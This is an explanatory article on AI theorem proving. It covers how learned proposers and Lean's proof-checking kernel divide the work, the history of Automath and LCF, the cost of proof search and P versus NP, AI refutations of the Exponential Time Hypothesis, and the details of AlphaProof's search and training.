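# Guessing and checking in AI mathematics: what learned search contributes and what formal proof checkers guarantee

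## What does it mean to propose a proof, and what does it mean to check one?

AI theorem proving uses trained models to find mathematical proofs. Most systems have two parts. The *proposer*, usually a neural network, suggests proof steps, lemmas or whole proofs without guaranteeing that any of them are correct. A small conventional program then checks each inference against fixed rules of logic. This program is part of a *proof assistant*, software for stating theorems and building machine-checkable proofs. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while at Microsoft. Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are older. AI theorem proving now extends well beyond textbook exercises. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts how the mathematician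 Levent Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean's language in November 2026.

### One theorem, two proofs

A very small theorem is enough to show how the two parts fit together. If n is an even number, then m times n is even too, whatever m is. (All the numbers here are natural numbers: 0, 1, 2 and so on.)

A *natural-language proof*, the kind that journals and textbooks print, might go like this. Since n is even, n = k + k for some number k. Then mn = m(k + k) = mk + mk. This is mk added to itself, so mn is even.

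A *formal proof* makes the same argument in a language so exact that a program can check every inference. This version, with four lines of proof below the statement, adapts an example from the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*:

```lean
example (m n : Nat) (h : Even n) : Even (m * n) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  use m * k
  rw [hk]
  ring
```

The top line states the theorem that m * n is even, given numbers m and n and the fact h that n is even. Each line below it is a *tactic*, a command that turns the current goal into simpler goals or closes it. While someone writes the proof, Lean displays the *proof state*, the goals still to prove and the assumptions available for each. In this proof, it changes as follows.

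| After this line | Available | Still to prove |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | numbers m, n; the fact h, that n is even | m * n is even |
| `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h` | numbers m, n, k; the fact hk, that n = k + k | m * n is even |
| `use m * k` | the same | m * n = m * k + m * k |
| `rw [hk]` | the same | m * (k + k) = m * k + m * k |
| `ring` | | nothing |

The first tactic corresponds to writing "since n is even, n = k + k for some number k". To show that a number is even, you have to provide another number that doubles to it, which the `use` command does. Then `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces n with k + k, and `ring` proves equations that follow from the ordinary laws of addition and multiplication.

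Three of these lines are close to routine. The other, `use m * k`, takes a very small idea. If a proposer wrote `use m + k` instead, Lean would accept the line, because m + k is a valid number. The goal would become m * n = (m + k) + (m + k), and the rewriting step would go through as before. The attempt would fail only at `ring`, because the equation is false for most values of m and k. The bad guess would use a little computing time and prove nothing.

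A theorem this easy can be proved without even the small idea. *Mathematics in Lean* also proves it by giving Lean's simplifier a list of standard facts about odd and even numbers. The simplifier, which has had no training, then completes the proof on its own by applying rewriting rules.

`Even` and `ring` both come from *Mathlib*, the main human-reviewed library of definitions and theorems for Lean. Hales reports that it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. Its size matters as much to a proposer as to a person, because either can cite a result such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality from the library instead of proving it.

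Lean also deliberately lets users skip a proof. The word `sorry` closes any goal, and people use it as a placeholder while they get the outline of a long argument right. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows `sorry` closing the goal 2 = 2 without proving anything. It can close Fermat's Last Theorem in the same way. Lean attaches a warning to every such theorem, but a more reliable test is to run a command that lists all the axioms the theorem rests on. An *axiom* is a statement that the system takes as true without proof. According to Lean's reference manual, three axioms turn up routinely in ordinary mathematics. One is a form of the axiom of choice, another makes logically equivalent propositions equal, and the third covers constructions like clock arithmetic, where 1 and 13 become the same hour. `sorry` relies on a separate axiom called `sorryAx`, so a gap anywhere in the argument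 shows up on the list.

### Why the part that finds a proof needs no trust

A list of tactics is a set of instructions for building a *proof term*, a single expression in a much plainer language than the one people type. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean parses the text, expands the abbreviations, and translates the result into this core language. The translation, called elaboration, fills in everything a human reader would take as understood. Lean then passes the result to the *kernel*, the small program that determines whether Lean accepts the proof. The kernel can be small because the core language is simple.

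The proof term for the theorem above is a function. It takes m, n, k and a proof that n = k + k, and returns a pair consisting of the number mk and a proof that mn = mk + mk. In Lean's logic, every statement is a type, in roughly the programmer's sense of the word, and the proofs of a statement are the expressions of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the right type. The advantage of this work is that it is routine and requires no ideas.

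The check does not depend on how anyone found the term. Lean's tutorial proves the statement "p and q and p" from p and q twice, first with a step-by-step list of tactics and then with a shorter list, and the two printed terms are identical.

A proof, like a factorization, can be checked without knowing how it was found. Finding the factors of 8051 takes some effort, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8051 takes one multiplication, which is equally convincing whether the factors came from a number theorist or a lookup table. With proofs, the gap between the effort of finding and the effort of checking is far wider. In Lean, one can write a tactic that deletes all the remaining goals. The machinery that runs tactics then has nothing left to do, as if the proof were complete, but the proof term still has a hole in it, and the kernel rejects it. For this reason, according to Lean's reference manual,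 bugs in tactics "do not threaten the soundness of Lean as a whole". Adam Chlipala's textbook on the Rocq system makes the point more generally, in a passage quoted in *Type Checking in Lean 4*, saying that to believe a proof, "we can ignore the possibility of bugs during search".

Nobody designed this arrangement for neural networks, but the argument doesn't depend on what does the searching. If a language model replaces the tactic, the kernel still rejects its incorrect proofs. Some systems rely on this heavily. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) reports that Goedel-Prover, an open model that writes whole Lean proofs, made up to 25,600 attempts at its hardest problems. It would be absurd to ask a human referee to check that many attempts, but a kernel can check them all, and a single correct proof is enough to establish the theorem.

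### Automath and LCF

The design is nearly sixty years old. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn had developed Automath, a language for complete formal proofs, by 1968. By 1977 L. S. Jutting had used it to formalise Edmund Landau's *Foundations of Analysis*, which builds the complex numbers up from pure logic. In *Why not just use Lean?*, Paulson (2026) reckons that Automath could have handled almost anything formalised since, though with horrible notation and no automation. Its lasting contribution to trust in proofs is a principle now named after de Bruijn. If a system stores the low-level proof in full, as a *proof object*, anyone who doubts it can write a small checker and run it. Lean's proof terms are proof objects in this sense.

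Robin Milner, a British computer scientist, ran into the drawback at Stanford in 1972. Proof objects filled the memory of his system, LCF, which ran on a machine that could address little more than a megabyte (Paulson 2022, *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*). In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner stored only theorems and discarded their proofs. He used an abstract type to stop anyone from faking a theorem. His programming language, ML, lets a programmer define a type of object that only a few named functions can create. Milner made "theorem" such a type, with the axioms and rules of inference as its only sources. For example, one function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Users can write search programs of any complexity on top of this, including tactics, which come from Edinburgh LCF, but a program can obtain a theorem only by calling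 those functions. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL*, by Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, describes how Isabelle still relies on this design.

Both designs let an untrusted program do the searching, but only one stores a proof object. That object is a certificate that a sceptic can check with different software, trusting only that software and the logic. A system on Milner's plan saves a great deal of memory by keeping the theorem without a certificate, but the sceptic then has to trust the kernel that was running at the time. Paulson, who helped to create Isabelle and so is not neutral, thinks proof objects are a waste. In July 2026, a bug in Lean's kernel let through a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, and an independent checker passed it too. Paulson (2026) wrote afterwards, in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, that he knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that the first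 had missed.

The argument that checking proofs takes too much computation looks weaker than it did. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now ships with four additional kernels for rechecking proofs. One of them, con-leche, checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. People also used it when Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, which was possible because there was a proof object to run it on.

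### Guessing before proving

Mathematicians distinguished finding a result from proving it long before machines did either. Henri Poincaré wrote in *Science and Method* (1908) that we prove by logic and discover by intuition, and he gave an example from his own work. He had been studying functions he called Fuchsian when he left home for a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus, it occurred to him that the transformations he had used to define these functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He had no time to check the idea but felt certain of it, and he verified it after returning to Caen. Poincaré acknowledged that this feeling of certainty is sometimes wrong, and that one finds out only when trying to write the proof.

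In *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), Jacques Hadamard described mathematical discovery as a sequence in which verification is a separate, conscious stage after the moment of illumination. George Pólya was less interested in flashes of insight than in the everyday reasons people have for believing what they cannot yet prove. He described patterns in this reasoning in *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954). For example, if a conjecture implies another statement that turns out to be true, the conjecture becomes more credible but remains unproved. Pólya held that a mathematician has to guess a theorem before proving it, and guess the idea of the proof before working out the details.

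A language model inside a theorem prover does something that looks similar from the outside. It takes the theorem or the current proof state as text and computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Repeating this fragment by fragment gives a probability for each possible next tactic. Sampling from these probabilities produces a set of candidates, with the likelier ones appearing more often. For example, given that n = k + k and the goal that m * n is even, a well-trained model should assign most of the probability to `use m * k`, and it can do so without deriving anything. In comparisons between people and such systems, *intuition* here means only a judgement about what is true or worth trying that comes without a derivation. Using the word does not imply that a network understands the problem or has any experience of it.

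Both judgements are quick, draw on many earlier examples, and are wrong often enough to need checking, but they come from different sources. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes language models as learning correlations between words from large bodies of text, rather than manipulating symbols by rule. This describes the first stage of training reasonably well, but it is less complete for later training, which can also use the checker's verdicts. In the paper's experiments, the model wrote complete proofs, and Lean marked the first tactic in each that produced an error. In a failed proof, the tactics before that point earned a better score than the ones from there on. After this training, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 59.2% of the problems in miniF2F, a benchmark largely of competition mathematics, with 64 attempts at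 each, up from 56.7% before. On ProofNet, which consists of undergraduate problems, it solved about 19% both before and after, with the same number of attempts. The gain was small and uneven, but it means that such a network's judgement of a step depends partly on what a kernel and its surrounding software accepted in the past.

Kim and Yun's scoring also shows a limit of step-by-step checking. It counts a tactic that produces no error as logically sound even if the tactic contributes nothing to a finished proof, so the hopeless `use m + k` is a sound step. Lean can establish that a move is legal, but another component has to estimate whether it is promising. In a system with a trained proposer, that component is the network.

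Two more differences matter for what follows. A model's preference comes as a number, which a search program can use to decide where to spend its next second of computing time; Poincaré's hunch on the omnibus came with no such figure attached, and he could not have had 25,600 of them before lunch. And when Poincaré went home to verify his idea, he used the same mind that had produced it. A kernel shares no training with the network whose proofs it checks, and has no stake in their being right. (The line between guessing and deriving is less clean inside the proposer itself. Recent models often write out long chains of reasoning before they commit to a proof, and some of that is derivation by any standard, though not of a kind that comes with a guarantee.)

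### What the division of labour has to deliver

The learned part is useful only if it finds proofs that would otherwise be missed or found later. The alternative is *systematic search*, which works through candidates by fixed rules with no trained model. The simplifier that proved the even-number theorem used no neural network, and much routine mathematics may not need one either. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system with a learned guide, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but that result does not show how far a search without the guide would have got with the same computing time. Measuring what the guide contributes requires comparing learned proposal with systematic search on the same problems, using similar amounts of computation.

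The other thing to establish is *containment*, meaning whether a proposer's errors only waste time and stay out of the accepted result. Some suggestive evidence comes from OpenAI's release of 722 AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026. Around 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean. Three of the papers have since been retracted over a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. Containment would predict this, but the support is weak. If Lean code made no difference and the three errors were independent, all three would fall among the papers without Lean code about one time in six. The evidence is weaker still because the three papers had the same sign error, so the errors were probably not independent.

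Trusting a checked proof also depends on two conditions. The kernel must be free of *soundness bugs*, errors that let it accept a proof of something false, and the Collatz episode shows that this condition can fail. The formal statement must also say what the mathematician meant, which no kernel can decide. How strictly a proof should be checked depends on who or what proposed it. Lean's reference manual distinguishes "honest" proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit a flaw in the system. Unreviewed AI-generated proofs go in the second category, and the manual recommends its strictest check for them.

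## Why can't a computer simply try every proof?

In principle, a computer can try every proof. A formal proof is a finite string of symbols, so a program could generate every string in order of length and run a checker on each. If the statement has a proof, the program will eventually find it. If not, the program will run forever, and there is no general way to tell during the search which case applies.

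In 1936 Alan Turing set out to show that no machine can take any formula of logic and eventually report whether it is provable, in a passage that the blog post *godels lost letter* (2009) reproduces. His result also means that we can't always compute how long to search before giving up. If a computable rule gave a maximum length for the shortest proof of every statement that has one, a machine could check every string up to that length and, if none was a proof, report that the statement is unprovable. Turing's result rules out such a machine, so there is no such rule. Looking for a refutation at the same time doesn't help, because some statements have neither a proof nor a refutation, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931.

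Checking a given proof is far easier than searching for one. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, notes that a machine can recognise formal proofs in polynomial time, meaning that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length. This is only loosely true of Lean, since a short proof can require the kernel to carry out a long calculation, but one of Lean's checkers can still check all of Mathlib in under two minutes. An extra step in a proof usually adds a little to the checking time, but it multiplies the number of candidate proofs by the number of options for that step.

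### The search tree

Nearly all strings of symbols are gibberish, so practical provers search through tactics instead. Take the theorem that n² is even exactly when n is even. One tactic splits it into two goals, both of which must be proved: if n is even then n² is even, and if n² is even then n is even. For the second goal, only one approach has to work. A prover could write n² = k + k and look for a number that doubles to n, but there is no obvious way to find that number from k. It could also prove the equivalent statement that an odd number has an odd square, which takes a line of algebra.

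The search forms a tree with the theorem at the top. Each goal branches into the tactics that might apply to it, and each tactic branches into the goals it produces. A goal is proved if at least one of its tactics succeeds, and a tactic succeeds only if all the goals it produces are proved. A branch is finished when a tactic leaves no goals. AlphaProof searches such a tree.

*LeanDojo-v2* (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026), a software library for training and running provers, describes the search more simply. Each node is a complete proof state, each tactic leads from one state to another, and the search ends at a state with no goals left. A tactic that causes an error leaves the state unchanged.

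Searching for a proof of each goal separately can save an enormous amount of work. Suppose a theorem splits into two goals, each needing five more steps with 50 options per step. Searching them separately means trying at most 2 × 50⁵ sequences, or 625 million. Treating them as one ten-step problem means trying up to 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷. The saving is smaller when the goals share an unknown, such as a number that has to meet two conditions at once, because a choice that proves one goal may make the other impossible to prove.

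### Fifty options at each of ten steps

Suppose a proof takes ten steps, each step has 50 options, and only one sequence of steps works. There are about 10¹⁷ possible sequences, so a program that checked a million a second would need about 3,100 years to try them all.

Suppose a proof has ten steps and a proposer picks the right option half the time at each one. A full attempt succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so it takes about 1,000 attempts on average. If something flags each wrong step immediately, the proposer can retry that step instead of starting over. It then needs two tries per step on average, or about 20 in all.

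| | Errors show only at the end | Errors show at once |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic search | up to 10¹⁷ full sequences | up to 500 single steps |
| Proposer that is right half the time | about 1,000 full attempts | about 20 single steps |

Immediate feedback on each step helps the untrained program even more than it helps the proposer. With that feedback, systematic search needs at most 50 tries at each of ten steps, or 500 in total. A combination lock would be similarly easy to open if it clicked at every correct digit. The proposer's advantage is largest when wrong steps aren't revealed right away.

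In real proofs, many wrong steps survive for a while before they fail. Lean rejects an illegal tactic at once, but the bad guess `use m + k` in the even-number proof was legal and didn't fail until two steps later. If every wrong step in the ten-step example survived for two more steps, systematic search would have to try about 2,500 continuations of each wrong option, or roughly 1.2 million in total. Some dead ends last much longer than that. No program can recognise all of them, because it would have to decide whether any given goal is provable.

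Most theorems have many proofs, and often the order of the steps doesn't matter, so assuming a single right path is too pessimistic. If two of the 50 options worked at every step, systematic search would have to try about a thousand times fewer sequences per proof found.

Steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose the proposer is right 90% of the time at nine routine steps but only once in a thousand tries at the tenth, which contains the idea. It then needs about 2,600 full attempts on average. With feedback after each step, it needs about 1,010 attempts at single steps, including 1,000 at the hard one. The calculation also assumes that the choices are independent, but an early error in the model's interpretation of a theorem will probably lead to bad choices throughout the proof, and may well recur on the next attempt.

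### Steps with no list of options

Some steps have infinitely many options. The tactic `use` accepts any expression for a number, so a program cannot try them all. But it can try the simplest ones first, which works well for the even-number theorem. Only 21 expressions consist of m, n or k alone or the sum or product of two of them, and these include the correct choice, m * k.

Lemmas are harder to list. A prover may introduce any statement as an intermediate result, prove it, and then use it. With a vocabulary of only 20 symbols, there are about 10³⁹ strings of 30 symbols. Even if only one in a billion made sense, 10³⁰ would remain. Mathlib's vocabulary is much larger.

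Proofs by induction often need a statement that appears nowhere in the original goal. Induction proves a statement for every natural number by proving it for 0 and then showing that if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1. For example, we can try to prove by induction that the sum of the first n odd numbers is always a perfect square. The induction hypothesis is that this sum is some square, a². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and there is no obvious reason for a² + 2n + 1 to be a square. But if we instead prove the stronger statement that the sum is exactly n², the next sum is n² + 2n + 1, which is (n + 1)². The stronger statement is easier to prove, but the prover has to come up with it.

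Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that any proof in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", can be rewritten without lemmas. But removing the lemmas can turn a proof that fits on a page into one too long to write down, so a search that never has to guess a lemma may have to find a far longer proof.

### Many attempts at one problem

A model that writes a whole proof in one go gets no feedback until it has finished, so it often makes many attempts. Researchers report the results as *pass@k*, the share of problems the model solves in at least one of k attempts. Kim and Yun's 59.2% on miniF2F is a pass@64 score.

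Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 2% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that 32 attempts all fail is 0.98³², or about 52%, so the chance of at least one success is about 48%. Even a very small chance per attempt can be enough if there are many attempts. A model with one chance in 10,000 per attempt would solve the problem about 92% of the time if it made 25,600 attempts, the number that Goedel-Prover used on its hardest problems.

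An average success rate of 2% does not guarantee a pass@32 of 48%, however. On a benchmark of 100 problems, a model might have a 2% chance of solving each one, or it might always solve two and never solve the other 98. Its pass@1 would be 2% either way, but its pass@32 would be about 48% in the first case and still 2% in the second. Extra attempts help only with problems the model has some chance of solving.

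The measure also assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded, which is the kernel's job when the proofs are formal.

### P versus NP

Complexity theory is the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class in which every yes answer has a solution that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same.

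Proof search with a length limit is in NP. Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, showed that deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most k symbols is *NP-complete*, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. The problem is NP-complete even in propositional logic, which has "and", "or" and "not" but no "for all". Gödel had raised the question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. Cook writes that if P = NP and the algorithm were practical, a computer could find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length.

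Nobody has shown that this is impossible. Gödel claimed in his letter that, for first-order logic, the time needed to decide the question must grow at least as fast as k. Buss proved that claim, but it is a very weak limit, since just writing out a proof of k symbols takes k steps. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine.

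Even an answer to the P versus NP question might have little bearing on practice. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, but Cook points out that no computer could run it even for n = 10. Conversely, P ≠ NP would mean only that every algorithm is slow on some inputs. Fortnow notes that existing solvers and neural networks could still work well on the problems people care about. The theorems mathematicians want to prove are not a random or worst-case sample of all statements, and a trained proposer can use whatever patterns they share.

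### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a more specific conjecture about hard search problems, was disproved in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. Suppose a panel has n light switches, and each rule about them can be satisfied in up to three ways, for example by having switch 2 on, switch 5 off or switch 9 on. The problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Trying them all means checking up to 2ⁿ settings. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT would need at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero.

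Two AI systems independently refuted ETH. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, using 14 million output tokens (short fragments of text). OpenAI announced its own refutation on October 26. Both results have Lean proofs. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but that bound still refutes ETH. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider confirmed that the formal statement matches its intended meaning.

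Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of OpenAI's methods with a tiny example. There are three switches and two rules: "1 or 2 is on" and "2 or 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. The rules share switch 2, so it is not possible to count the settings for each rule separately and multiply. The method therefore adds a dial, T, that gradually replaces switch 2 with switch 3 in the second rule. At T = 0 the puzzle is unchanged. At T = 1 the second rule mentions only switch 3, so the puzzle splits in two and the count is easy: 3 × 1 = 3. In between, the formula for the count gives 5 − 2T, a straight line. Knowing its value and slope at T = 1 is enough to work back to the answer, 5, at T = 0. The full algorithm does this with much larger puzzles and more complicated curves. (OpenAI's best bound comes from a different method, in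 an appendix.)

The resulting speed-up is extremely small. The exponent falls from n to a constant times n · log log n / √(log n), and the denominator grows so slowly that the constant matters a great deal. Szeider calculated that the algorithm behind the best bound tries everything on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the switches and rules). That number has more than 39,000 digits, compared with about 80 for the number of atoms in the observable universe. Dias and Lima found that, for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, the proof guarantees an improvement over brute force only when the size of the input is a number with more than a billion binary digits.

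Using the algorithm to find proofs would also require translating proof search into 3-SAT, and the translation can add so many variables that the algorithm's advantage is lost. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that, for this reason, the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives an example where even a modest increase is too much. If a problem requires a chosen set of points in a network to be connected, a natural translation uses about n log n variables for n points, and the new bound is then no longer subexponential in n. For proof search, the formula has to describe the checker's work as well as the proof. If checking a proof of k symbols takes k² steps, the standard translation has at least k² variables, and solving it with the new algorithm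 would take longer than trying every proof of that length.

Most of the theory built on ETH needs only small changes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It implies that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in about 2 to the power n^0.99 steps, or with any other exponent below 1 in place of 0.99. The new algorithms don't come close to contradicting it, and many results that relied on ETH still hold with slightly weaker bounds.

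Practical solvers for problems like 3-SAT never depended on ETH being false. Most use conflict-driven clause learning, a form of systematic search. When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver identifies the choices that caused it and adds a rule against repeating that combination. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method. He also recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs and verifying them. Less than five years later, AI models were finding the proofs themselves, while P versus NP was still open.

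## How does AlphaProof join a learned guide to a proof checker?

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches a tree of Lean tactics, using a neural network to choose which parts of the tree to explore. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) traces the design to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. In AlphaProof, the positions are proof states, the moves are tactics, and Lean enforces the rules. Proving a theorem is easier in one respect because there is no opponent. A chess program cannot take back a move, but a prover can drop any tactic at any time, and it needs only one complete proof.

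DeepMind has not released AlphaProof's code, but two open provers from autumn 2026 follow its search closely and help fill in the details. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) built its prover around a network about half the size of AlphaProof's.

### From a proof state to six tactics

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, according to the supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper. The network reads the text of a proof state and produces two outputs. The *policy* gives a probability for each possible next tactic. The *value* estimates how many more tactics the proof will need, with the possible answers divided into 64 bins. NanoProof also uses bins, and its estimate is the average weighted by probability, so a state with half the probability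 on 3 steps and half on 7 gets an estimate of 5.

The value lets the search abandon a legal but hopeless tactic early. In the even-number proof, a well-trained network should immediately assign a poor value to the bad guess `use m + k`, two steps before `ring` fails.

When the search reaches a new state, the network samples six tactics and Lean runs each of them. The search discards any tactic that causes an error. Each of the others leads to a new state, which the network then evaluates. The six samples sometimes include duplicates, which reduced the number of different tactics at 32% of states in one typical NanoProof run. NanoProof also discards tactics that lead back to a goal already on the path, and in a typical run these made up 18% of the otherwise valid ones.

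Six tactics are few for a step that may have infinitely many options, and if the right one isn't among them, further search among those six won't find it. AlphaProof therefore uses *progressive sampling*, which draws more tactics from the network at states that the search visits often. Wang and colleagues give the rule as M ≤ C × N^α, where N is the number of visits to a state and M is the number of times the network has already evaluated it. AlphaProof sets C to 0.01 and α to 0.6. If it applies the rule in the same form, a state gets its second batch of six after about 2,150 visits and its third after about 6,800. AlphaProof's searches in training start with a budget of only 250 rounds, so a state often gets only its first six tactics.

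### Choosing where to look next

Each round of search, or *simulation*, starts at the theorem and works down the tree, choosing one tactic at each state until it reaches a state to expand. The network's estimate for the new state then passes back up and updates the states above it. In REAP, the search chooses the tactic with the highest score, and the score has two parts:

score = 0.99^(steps left) + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

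The first part favours tactics that seem to lead to short proofs. "Steps left" is the estimated number of tactics still needed after this one, so a tactic that finishes the proof scores 1. The second part favours tactics that the search has tried less often. N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of visits to this tactic, and P is the weight the policy gives this tactic, as a share of the total. The coefficient c grows slowly with N, as 0.001 + ln((N + 3201)/3200). AlphaProof's supplement lists the same constants.

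Suppose a state has two tactics with equal shares. The first leaves an estimated 4 steps to go and the second leaves 8, so the first parts of their scores are 0.96 and 0.92. The search keeps taking the first tactic, but the second tactic's bonus grows as visits to the state accumulate. If the second has had only 10 visits, the search goes back to it at about 200 visits to the state. An overoptimistic estimate for the wrong tactic can therefore delay the search from trying the right one, but doesn't rule it out.

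AlphaProof reduces the effect of the policy's probabilities on this score by flattening them with a "temperature" of 200. If it does this in the same way as REAP, a tactic that the network rates 500 times as likely as another gets only about 3% more weight. In REAP, however, a tactic that appears three times among the six samples does get three times the weight. The policy mainly affects the search earlier, by determining which tactics enter the tree. The search then chooses among them mainly by their value.

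Wang and colleagues tested how much the value contributes by setting every estimate to zero. With 32 attempts per problem, REAP then solved 193 of 244 miniF2F problems, compared with 195 when it used the estimates. On the 193 problems both versions solved, proofs averaged 17.4 tactics without the estimates and 16.5 with them. In this system, the value made proofs slightly shorter and hardly changed which theorems it could prove. The result may not carry over to AlphaProof, which is larger and works on harder problems.

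### When every goal needs a proof

When a tactic leaves several goals, AlphaProof adds a special node to the tree. According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by AlphaProof's co-developer Julian Schrittwieser, this node takes the value of its hardest goal. If one goal needs 3 more steps and the other 7, the node counts as 7 steps from the end, not the total of 10.

This fits the way AlphaProof scores a proof. It deducts one point for each tactic, according to Boulay, Moulin and Chai's slides, *Alphaproof and the IMO*. In NanoProof's version, the total deduction is the length of the longest branch, so splitting a theorem into two independent goals of five steps each loses no more points than leaving one goal of five steps. When choosing between unproved goals, REAP favours the harder one. This makes sense because a single unprovable goal makes the whole branch fail, which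 would waste any time spent on the easy goals.

The penalty counts tactics, however, regardless of how much each one does. Wang and colleagues compared their network before and after reinforcement learning on 151 problems that it could solve at both stages. The average proof fell from 21.7 tactics to 5.2, but the typical tactic grew from 19 characters to 66 and took Lean more than three times as long to run. Some of the apparent gain came from combining several steps into one tactic. Many of AlphaProof's published proofs also contain single tactics that run over several lines.

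The search has found a proof once every branch ends in a state with no goals, but its records alone don't establish the theorem. Kripner and Straka found that their interface to Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, so they export each finished proof as ordinary Lean code and verify it again. REAP also replays the chosen tactics, starting from the original theorem, and runs Lean's usual checks on the result.

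### Eighty million practice problems

AlphaProof's network first trained on 300 billion tokens of text, mostly mathematics and code, and then on 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from Mathlib. The second stage taught it to imitate human proof steps. To get much further, it needed to practice proving statements, but people have written relatively few in formal languages. AlphaZero didn't have this problem in chess because it could generate any number of games from the starting position.

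DeepMind dealt with the shortage by autoformalisation. It trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million natural-language problems into Lean, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the *Nature* paper, reports that this produced 80 million formal statements, which is about 80 for each original problem.

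Training then ran as a loop of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts. AlphaProof searched for proofs of statements in half of its attempts and for disproofs in the other half. Each success that Lean verified went into a store of examples. The policy trained on the successful tactics, which made similar tactics more likely in similar states, and the value trained on the actual number of steps remaining. A tenth of the training material still came from Mathlib.

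With 80 million statements, the choice of what to attempt matters a great deal. A theorem that the network always proves teaches it little, and so does one that it never proves. AlphaProof's scheduler gives each statement a weight that determines how often it comes up:

| Statement | Weight |
|---|---|
| new, or proved on some attempts but not reliably | 1 |
| still undecided after 8 attempts | 0.1 |
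| proved at least 12 times in a row | 0.001 |
| disproved | 0 |

AlphaProof's supplement gives the weights and thresholds, and NanoProof's description of its own scheduler helps explain how they work. AlphaProof's scheduler picks a statement at the edge of the network's ability a thousand times as often as one the network has mastered. It also gives the first search for a statement 250 simulations and raises the budget by 17% after each failure, reaching the limit of 16,000 after 27 failures. A hopeless statement therefore uses little computing time at first.

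### Why a mistranslated problem still gives a valid lesson

A translator that works through a million problems will get many of them wrong. Suppose a textbook asks for a proof that (a − b) + b = a, and the translator declares a and b to be natural numbers. Subtraction on natural numbers in Lean never goes below 0, so 0 − 1 is defined as 0. With a = 0 and b = 1, the left side is 0 + 1 = 1, but a is 0, so the formal statement is false.

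AlphaProof can disprove it with this counterexample, and Lean checks the disproof. The resulting training example is correct whatever the textbook's claim meant, because it records only that certain tactics refute a certain formal statement. The textbook's claim isn't part of the example, so the network isn't taught that it is false.

AlphaProof doesn't need an answer key for training, since Lean checks each proof against its formal statement. Relying on a key would make training more fragile, because if a translator changed a question but kept the original answer, the system would learn to give a wrong answer to the new question.

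Other mistranslations produce statements that are true but useless. If the translator leaves out half of what a problem asks for, the rest may be trivial to prove. If it adds an assumption that contradicts the others, anything can be proved from them, and the network gets practice at spotting contradictions. When AlphaProof can neither prove nor disprove a statement, it stores nothing. In all these cases the translator's error takes up computing time but doesn't add a false example to the training data.

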